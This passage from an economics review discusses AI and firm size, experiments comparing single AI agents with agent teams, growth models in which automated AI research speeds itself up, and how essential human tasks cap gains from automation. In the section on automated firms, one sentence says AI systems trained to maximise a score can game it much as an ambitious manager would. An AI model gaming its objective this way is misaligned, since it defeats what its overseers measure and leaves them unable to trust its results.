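In their model, whoever owns a shop has a stronger reason to invest effort in it. A café manager who owns the café still benefits from having learned the neighbourhood's tastes if she falls out with the chain. As long as that knowledge exists only in her head, she should own the café. Once AI has recorded it, the head office can own the café and the knowledge together, and can also coordinate all its cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

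g > (N/K) · (1 + a · (N+1)/(N−1))

Here g is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on extra effort, N is the number of cafés, K is the number the head office can process, and a is the share of that return a manager could get without the chain. With 100 cafés and a at 0.2, a head office that can process 50 cafés needs g above 2.4. If AI lets it process all 100, g only has to exceed 1.2.

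Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence mostly concerns older technology, much of it in retail chains. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They also point to rising concentration in other industries, including banking and airlines, and to studies in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger. This is weak evidence about AI. A firm's market share does not measure how much its local managers decide, and large retailers could have grown through cheaper shipping or better buying terms.

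Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local because people still handle rare cases better, some reactions must happen faster than a signal can travel to a distant computer and back, and laws may require a human decision. They also accept that AI can give local businesses knowledge that was held centrally. An independent café with an AI adviser that knows everything a chain's head office knows might not need the chain. They still expect central control to prevail where local decisions depend heavily on each other.

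### Reports that lie and plans that distort

Their list of counterarguments leaves out people who have reasons to hide what they know. A factory that could make 120 units may produce only 105 if next year's target will be whatever it makes this year. Soviet managers did this regularly, and economists call it the ratchet effect. Better computers don't help much if the numbers going into them are false. Sensors and sales records are harder to fake than a manager's report, so AI should reduce the problem. But somebody still decides when the machines run at full speed, and that person can hold output down without falsifying any record.

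A plan can also distort the data it relies on, even when everyone reports honestly. If a chain orders stock according to past sales, a product that was never on the shelf has no sales, so the system doesn't order it the next month either. The problem is worse for a whole economy. Ludwig von Mises, whose work started the debate that Hayek joined, argued that without private ownership there would be no genuine market prices for machines and factories. An AI planner that had learned from market prices would lose its source of new prices if it replaced the market.

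This last objection applies strongly to a single planner for the whole economy, but much less to a few very large firms that still trade with each other. AI could therefore make firms much bigger without making central planning work.

### What an automated firm could do more cheaply

In a fully automated firm, AI systems would do all the work, including management. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that the ability to copy workers would matter more than how clever each one was. An automated firm could run ten thousand copies of its best manager, whereas a human firm takes years to train each one. The copies would share their training and could read the same records, so one could hand work to another with the full file instead of a summary. With no careers to protect, they would also have less reason to hide bad news or fight over budgets.

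In Williamson's model, these advantages raise p, and a small rise in p allows a much larger firm. In Becker and Murphy's model, they lower c. Neither model gives reason to expect errors to disappear. Williamson's losses occur even when people have identical goals, and AI systems that have learned to maximise a score can game it much as an ambitious manager would.

Small errors add up quickly in long chains of work. A process of 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100) if nobody corrects the mistakes. One remedy is to have three workers do each step and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the whole process then succeeds about 97 percent of the time, for three times the work. But if the workers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the success rate stays at 37 percent.

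AI workers are cheap to train because they are identical, but this also makes them poor at checking each other's work. A firm could use different models, outside tests or people to do the checking, but each brings back some of the coordination cost. If people do it, their time can limit output, as any other essential task can.

### Teams of AI agents in experiments

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of single agents and teams, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same instructions, tools and total budget of text to read and write.

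In the simplest team, several agents worked separately and the system pasted their answers together. In another, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked the results. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change in that rate for each kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
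| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Agents that discussed the work among themselves did best on web research (+9 percent) and office tasks (+6 percent), but did 42 percent worse on planning. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent.

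Teams did well when a task split into parts that didn't depend on each other. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did useful work.

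Coordination took up a lot of the work. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator 28, and a team with both a coordinator and discussion among its members 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns rise with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a large team would mean about 3.3 times as many turns. The curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, but it was fitted to averages for a few small teams and is weak evidence about larger ones. In separate tests with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and discussion teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. Becker and Murphy's trade-off predicts this kind of peak at an intermediate team size.

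Factual errors fell by about 23 percent on average in teams whose agents checked each other's work. But teams with a coordinator completed 46.3 percent of tasks, compared with 46.6 percent for a single agent, probably because the checking used up budget that a single agent could spend on the task.

The figure that separate agents amplify errors 17-fold is an estimate, taken from logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that separate agents fail 17 times as often. Averaged over all the tasks, they failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent (63 percent against 53 percent), and on the Minecraft planning task they failed nearly twice as often.

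Kim and colleagues also tried teams that mixed different models, which should make their mistakes less alike. On web research, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed discussion teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. The trial covered only 13 teams, but it suggests that diversity is not an easy fix for correlated mistakes.

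Their general rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. The rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tests, but its statistical support is weaker than they claim. Their strictest test supports the unsurprising result that teams do better on tasks where a single agent also does well. The term in their equation for extra agents helping less on those tasks does not pass that test. The office tasks also break the rule, since discussion teams improved there on a single agent's 63 percent success rate.

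If the rule did hold, better models would make teams less useful on any given task, and this may be happening. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two other 2025 studies in which teams often failed to beat a good single agent, and they treat this as support for central control.

These results are probably weak evidence about an automated firm, however. The models are about a year old, the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, and the average trial involved 4,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A firm needs many workers because its work is far too big for one, and none of these tasks was nearly that large. The experiments also gave single agents and teams equal budgets, whereas the main reason to run a team in practice is to spend more and finish sooner. The experiments are good evidence that adding agents creates overhead and helps little with sequential work, but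 they cannot show how large an organisation of AI agents could get.

### Do large systems decay?

Low coordination costs might not stay low. The economist Robin Hanson has argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large systems tend to rot as they age. As programmers add features to a program over the years, its parts come to depend on each other in ways nobody planned. Changes to one part then break others, until writing a new program takes less work than altering the old one. Hanson sees the same pattern in firms, legal systems and living things. An automated firm could replace an ageing AI worker with a fresh copy at almost no cost, but its software, records and internal rules would still become harder to change.

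Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reach a similar conclusion from a simulation of one boss and one perfectly honest subordinate. Each message between them gets slightly garbled, so the boss forms a slightly wrong picture and asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. In eight of the ten runs they show, control collapsed suddenly at an unpredictable time and never recovered. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but the simulation shows only that this can happen. Control did not collapse in their first version, in which the answers got worse in proportion to the questions, but only after they assumed that poor questions do disproportionate damage.

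Competition can keep the economy from decaying along with its aging firms by replacing them with new ones. If each firm loses 1 percent of its efficiency a year relative to a new one, and new firms replace 5 percent of the old ones every year, average efficiency settles about 17 percent below that of a new firm. This lowers the level of efficiency but not its long-run growth rate. If replacement stopped, the same decay would lower annual growth by one percentage point.

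Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition leaves out a disadvantage of central control. A firm that coordinates an entire industry may be more efficient than its rivals when it takes over, but no rival is left to replace it when it declines. It could set up new divisions to challenge the old ones, but its managers would then have to close parts of their own firm, and the people in any division built around the old systems would have good reason to resist.

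## How automation could make growth accelerate without end

An automated firm that ran perfectly and never aged would be very productive, but efficiency alone would not make growth keep speeding up. The case for acceleration rests on feedback loops, in which something growth produces, such as machines or better technology, becomes an input to further growth. Today these loops depend partly on scientists, whose numbers can grow only slowly. If machines could do the same work, more of them might be built within months.

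### Machines that build machines

If machines did all the work, including building and repairing other machines, the diminishing returns to capital described earlier would disappear, and output would be

Y = A · K

and the economy would grow at the rate

g = s · A − d

where s is the share of output that it invests, A is the output that a unit of capital makes in a year, and d is the share of capital that wears out.

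As in the earlier example of a tax on investment, an s of 20 percent, an A of 0.4 and a d of 5 percent give growth of 3 percent a year. At these values, an economy that had replaced every worker would grow only a little faster than rich countries do now, although it could keep growing without new inventions. To grow at 30 percent, it would have to raise s · A from 8 to 35 percent. It could do this by investing 87.5 percent of its output, leaving an eighth to live on, or by raising A to 1.75, so that a machine produced its own cost in about seven months instead of two and a half years.

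A depends mostly on the price of a machine that can replace a worker. If a robot makes $100,000 of output a year and costs $500,000, A is 0.2 and the economy shrinks by 1 percent a year, because robots wear out faster than it can replace them. If the same robot costs $57,000, the economy grows by 30 percent a year.

### When machines also do the research

Growth accelerates only if A keeps rising. If technology improved A by 1 percent a year, the growth rate in the example would rise from 3 percent to 8 percent after 50 years, 17 percent after 100 and 30 percent after nearly 150. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished this kind of acceleration from a kind in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. The second kind requires growth to speed up the arrival of new technology.

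Suppose machines do all the research but people are still needed to make goods. If the stock of machines grows 3 percent a year, so does research effort. When β (how fast ideas get harder to find) is 3 and λ is 1, technology then grows 1 percent a year. Output and the stock of machines grow about 1.5 times as fast as technology, because better technology makes more machinery worth buying. The 3 percent growth in machines therefore leads to only 1.5 percent growth in the next round. Growth keeps halving in this way and fades unless something else sustains it. If β is 1, the same 3 percent leads to 4.5 percent, and growth accelerates. The threshold between fading and accelerating growth is a β of 1.5.

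If machines also make all the goods, growth explodes for any value of β, though a high β delays it. Better technology then raises the growth rate of capital, from 3 percent to 11 percent when A doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Research effort grows that much faster too, so technology's growth rate at least doubles each time A doubles, and each doubling takes less time than the last. This result depends on machines doing everything. It is harder, but more useful, to work out how much automation is enough.

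### The explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better chips and software provide more computing for research, which improves chips and software again. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

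In a simplified version, effective computing is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of the hardware and the efficiency of the software. If computers do a share f of the research in a sector, a 1 percent rise in effective computing raises research effort there by f percent, which improves the sector's technology by f/β percent in the long run. Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 3.1 for the economy as a whole, in line with Bloom and colleagues' evidence, and values of 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware.

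Suppose computers do 20 percent of hardware research and effective computing rises 10 percent. Research effort in hardware then rises 2 percent, and dividing by 0.2 gives a 10 percent improvement in hardware, the same size as the original gain. If computers do more than 20 percent of the research, each round of improvement is bigger than the last.

When several sectors are automated, the strengths of their loops add up, and growth explodes if the total is above 1.

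| What computers take over | Total strength | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
| All research and the production of goods | about 7.5f | 13% |

In the last row, software and hardware contribute 6f. Computers that do a share f of the work of making goods add another f, because the extra output buys more chips. General technology adds about 0.5f, which is f/3.1 multiplied by 1.5 to account for the extra machinery it makes worthwhile.

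Hardware dominates the table because its β is so low. Fully automating software research, the possibility that gets the most attention, only just reaches the threshold by itself, and a small change in its β would move it above or below. However, hardware's low β reflects decades of progress in transistor density, and further gains may be harder to achieve.

A threshold of 13 percent means that computing must account for 13 percent of the response of research and production to more inputs, in every sector, not that 13 percent of workers must use AI or that AI must write 13 percent of the text. The condition determines only whether growth eventually accelerates, and a loop that barely passes the threshold could take many decades to have a noticeable effect.

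### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which software research is fully automated and every other sector is 5 percent automated. Starting from recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches infinite output within six years. In the simplified version of the model, full software automation adds 1 to the total strength of the feedback loops and the 5 percent automation elsewhere adds about 0.3, which puts the total well past the threshold.

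The six years start once software research is fully automated, which it is not today. The result also depends on β staying the same while technology improves far beyond anything in the historical data. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total in the simplified version would be 0.99, and growth would not explode. In the paper's model, the result still holds when machines cannot do some tasks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

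Each pass through the loop takes time, though, and equations of this kind usually leave that out. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this time the generation time and shows that growth reaches infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose every new AI system takes three months to build. Even if each improvement is much larger than the last, there are only four a year, so capability is finite at every date. If instead the first system takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months.

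Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a definite date. With fixed research effort, the idea production function makes A infinite at a definite date whenever φ is above 1. Ord replaces the power of A with A · log(A), which also rises faster than A. Capability that starts at 10 then reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 25 million after two, but it never becomes infinite. Whether a model predicts a definite date for infinity may therefore depend more on the choice of equation than on evidence about AI. For most practical purposes, whether there is such a date matters less than how fast growth is at the start.

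### Software that improves itself

Software could improve faster than any other part of the loop, because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. The AI research workforce could also be enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model produces about half a million tokens on a task that takes a researcher up to a working day, so OpenAI's daily output is equivalent to the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

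Whether such a workforce would keep speeding itself up depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The extra researchers multiply the rate of progress by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90 percent credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.83 for computer chess.

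Chan and colleagues calculate that, with the Ho and Whitfill averages (λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01) and no other obstacles, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the infinite series of doublings would take less than 19 months.

An average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. λ is usually at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If it were exactly 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. More worryingly, the high λ may reflect something else that grew along with the number of researchers.

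Computing power grew extremely fast in the same years. Chan and colleagues accept that this probably biases r upwards, since some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more computing or depended on it. Other errors bias r downwards. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable model may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

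### Computing power, data and time

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models and the rest went into experiments. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no extra computing power, most of them might be waiting for results.

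How much computing limits AI research depends on how large experiments have to be. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing for ten experiments the size of its best model's training run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can build a better model with the same computing, but it can still run only ten full-size experiments. If small experiments are informative, it can run thousands. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, but the value of some ideas only becomes clear at large scale.

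As a rough calculation, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold and computing for experiments grows threefold, rates close to recent estimates. If staff account for all the progress, r is about 1.25. If staff and experiments matter equally, r falls to about 0.56 when computing stays fixed, and software progress slows down.

Better algorithms may also need bigger machines. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability is

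C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past progress did favour large models. This may only mean that developers looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more computing every year. With fixed computing, they might look for other kinds, and might find them.

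Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn by attempting problems and having their answers checked automatically. Many tasks in AI research can be checked this way too, so data may limit progress less in software than in biology, where checks take months and cost money.

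The final training runs of the largest models can take three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can be. Developers could shorten the wait by improving a model repeatedly after its initial training, or by accepting a smaller gain from each round of the loop.

### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that in these models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so enough first-year students would do better AI research than the scientist who led the original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. With fixed computing and staff, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

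Greater AI capability alone is not enough, because the same computing is spread over more tasks. If a laboratory has 1,000 people and enough computing to do the work of 9,000 more, its research effort cannot exceed that of 10,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. Greater efficiency alone is not enough either, because the tasks left to people slow the rest. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited computing would raise research effort only about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumptions.

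He turns each requirement into a ratio that has to be above 1. The efficiency ratio is

growth in efficiency / growth in research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

where 0.92 means that the same computing does about 2.5 times as much work each year, and 0.86 means that staff grow about 2.4-fold. The capability ratio is

shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff) = 3.45

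where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he sets at 0.61.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share left to people from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of the software tasks that leading models complete in half of their attempts has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He estimates from the spread of human completion times in METR's 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work.

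Efficiency seems to be the tighter limit. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 percent of cases. Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of cases, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. In the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

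The high capability ratio may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks have clear success criteria, unlike choosing a research direction. Tadepalli points out that the model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Including it would probably lower both ratios, and the efficiency ratio has almost no room to fall.

### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid assuming a particular model of how people and machines work together. They ask how much a given improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next improvement. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff or computing. This happens if

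return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

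Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and seemed to speed up engineers little, if at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, productivity would have risen only about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, staff would have become about nine times as productive. The paper concludes that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

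The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of the cost of research. If labour counted for a third of research effort, the same fourfold gain would raise total effort by about 3 percent a point. But the gain may not have been spread evenly. If it all came in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19 percent a point before any allowance for labour's share. So the conclusion about today is fairly safe, but it would be a mistake to treat 9 percent as a stable property of AI.

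An acceleration could also be real but short-lived. If training needs two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Progress looks very fast for a while, then slows because the other process uses nearly all the remaining computing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and easily. For the same reason, AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work, and faster AI research would then do little for economic growth.

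### What the laboratories report

The best data on the loops are inside AI companies, and the published figures are self-reported. Anthropic has published the most:

- AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.
- The code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.
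- The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that its researchers find the tools valuable, since they could have used the computing for experiments instead. But the company did not publish the share itself, which could have risen from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, for example.

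These figures mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as many discoveries, especially if people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. A METR study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI tools made them slower, though they thought the tools had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than current ones.

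Anthropic's 26 percent is not comparable to the 17 percent threshold for software and hardware research, because it covers only one company's software work, weighted by staff time, and leaves out the role of computing in research. Even if 26 percent of all software research were automated in Davidson and colleagues' sense, hardware research would also need to be about 15 percent automated before growth exploded.

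The companies could produce better measurements fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how fast their algorithms are improving. They also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Comparing the answers would help show whether computing power is a serious bottleneck.

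### One family of growth models

Philip Trammell, an economist and one of Cunningham's co-authors, has criticised this research for relying mostly on one family of growth models, built on the idea production function. The models by Davidson, Tadepalli, and Ho and Whitfill all belong to this family and would share any mistake in the equation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The equation has a good record, but only for economies and industries where research effort grew gradually. It also implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026) for the warning that this may fail with very large amounts of research labour, since some problems have to be solved in sequence. For example, if software research could never go more than ten times as fast as it does now, 20 million automated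 researchers might push it to that limit. Software efficiency would then double about every two weeks instead of every 4.5 months, but its growth rate would stop rising, whatever the value of β.

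## When tasks that resist automation hold back output

Most of what an economy produces depends on many kinds of work, and people still do much of it. If the tasks machines can't do are essential, they may hold back total output however fast everything else improves. For example, software that doubled in efficiency every two weeks would not by itself build a house or look after a patient.

### Essential tasks

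In a task-based model, output needs many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. With two equally important tasks, output is

Y = [½ · Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. If σ is one half, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (½/Y₁ + ½/Y₂)

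When both tasks are at 1, output is 1. Raising the first task to 10 raises output to 1.8, and raising it to 1,000 raises output to just under 2. Even an infinite amount of the first task would only double output, because the second task, still at 1, is a weak link. The second task limits output whenever σ is below 1. If σ is 1 or more, an infinite amount of one task makes output infinite.

Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. He also warns that weak links may make AI's risks arrive sooner than its benefits. In the example, if the first task falls to a tenth of its normal amount, output falls by 82 percent. Someone who used an AI to hack the financial system could do this kind of damage long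 before the economy had gained much from AI.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the everyday form of this problem in the 1960s. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when he wrote it. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts get more expensive compared with machine-made goods. Haircuts, teaching and nursing follow the same pattern, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

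The disease can also slow growth. Suppose half of all workers make cars and half cut hair, and people always want the two in the same proportion, which means σ is zero. Productivity rises 3 percent a year in car making and stays the same in haircuts. Output grows 1.5 percent a year at first. After 50 years each car worker makes 4.4 times as many cars, but only 19 percent of workers still make cars, and output grows less than 0.6 percent a year. Output can never exceed twice its starting level.

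American farms and factories have improved much faster than schools and hospitals, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent. One explanation is that machines kept taking over new tasks, so the share of work that improves slowly kept shrinking.

### The gain from unlimited productivity

How much would output rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks? Let s be the share of all costs that goes to those tasks. In a competitive market, each group of tasks contributes its cost share to the sum inside the square brackets, so dividing the formula by Y^((σ−1)/σ) gives 1 = s + (1 − s). If the first group becomes infinitely productive, its part falls to zero, because the exponent is negative when σ is below 1. If nothing else changes, the new output Y′ satisfies

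(Y′/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

which gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to software, about 2 percent of US GDP, and to all cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. The table also shows a case in which the tasks left unautomated account for only 5 percent of costs.

| Infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
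|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, 33% of costs | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At a σ of one half, infinite software would make the country only 2 percent richer. At a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work would add about 19 percent to output (the paper gives 18). This would be a one-time gain in the level of output, but spread over ten years it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the usual rate.

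The formula probably understates the gain because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which in effect assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards. In Jones and Tonetti's example, these people earn half of all wages. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Once the country had built enough buildings and equipment to restore the old ratio of capital to output, the gain would be about 170 percent. These estimates are too optimistic for the early years, because many office workers would at first be less productive in jobs such as electrical work. But "only 18 percent" probably understates the long-run gain by a wide margin, even with weak links.

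### What we know about sigma

The gains in the table depend heavily on σ, but nobody has measured it directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, relying mainly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues puts that elasticity at about 0.3 on average, while two other studies, from 2021 and 2025, find values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates are upper limits for σ in Jones and Tonetti's model, because firms that buy more machines also give machines new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

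The share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose to 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

The fall in computing's share of income from 4.3 to 3.0 percent supports a σ below 1, but not one as low as 0.3. If computing became 100 times cheaper relative to everything else over this period, and the set of tasks stayed fixed, a σ of 0.3 would have reduced the share to about 0.2 percent. Under the same assumptions, the actual fall would imply a σ of about 0.92. Either σ is much closer to 1 than to 0.3, or computers took over many new tasks at the same time. Jones and Tonetti's theory allows the second explanation, but in that case the falling share is weak evidence about σ.

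Weak links also exist within single occupations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Charles Jones attributes this to the many parts of the job besides reading scans. That is plausible, though demand for scans may have grown for other reasons.

A much higher estimate comes from the shift to remote work during the Covid pandemic. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett used that shift to get a range from 0.5 to 10 for how easily remote tasks replace in-person ones. If the remote workforce became 1,000 times larger, output would rise 1.5- to 3-fold at the low end and 300-fold at the high end. The top of the range is hard to believe, because the pandemic mostly showed that the same people could do the same jobs from home, not that a thousand extra remote workers could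 replace a nurse or a plumber.

### How much past growth came from automation

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade. No such record exists, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports, to make one. It listed 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could do in principle and the industry needed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

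In American private business, the average share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

Switching a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at that moment, because a firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti therefore write

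TFP growth = h + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead over people)

where h is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from everything else. The lead is the number of percentage points a year by which machines improve faster than people. For 1950 to 2023 the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. So nearly all TFP growth came from using machines that improved quickly.

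They then estimated that if machines had kept improving at the same speed but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth. As with the car makers in the earlier example, machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that almost no income went to them, and further improvement would have added very little. If automation had stopped in 1987, retail and software would have lost about half of their later TFP growth, and computer manufacturing a fifth.

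The conclusion that growth needs machines to keep taking over new tasks is fairly convincing, but the 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, implying that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper reports no freeze result for that case. ChatGPT's estimate of how far machines had taken over a particular task in 1957 could be little more than a plausible guess. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its error, but had not done so in the March version.

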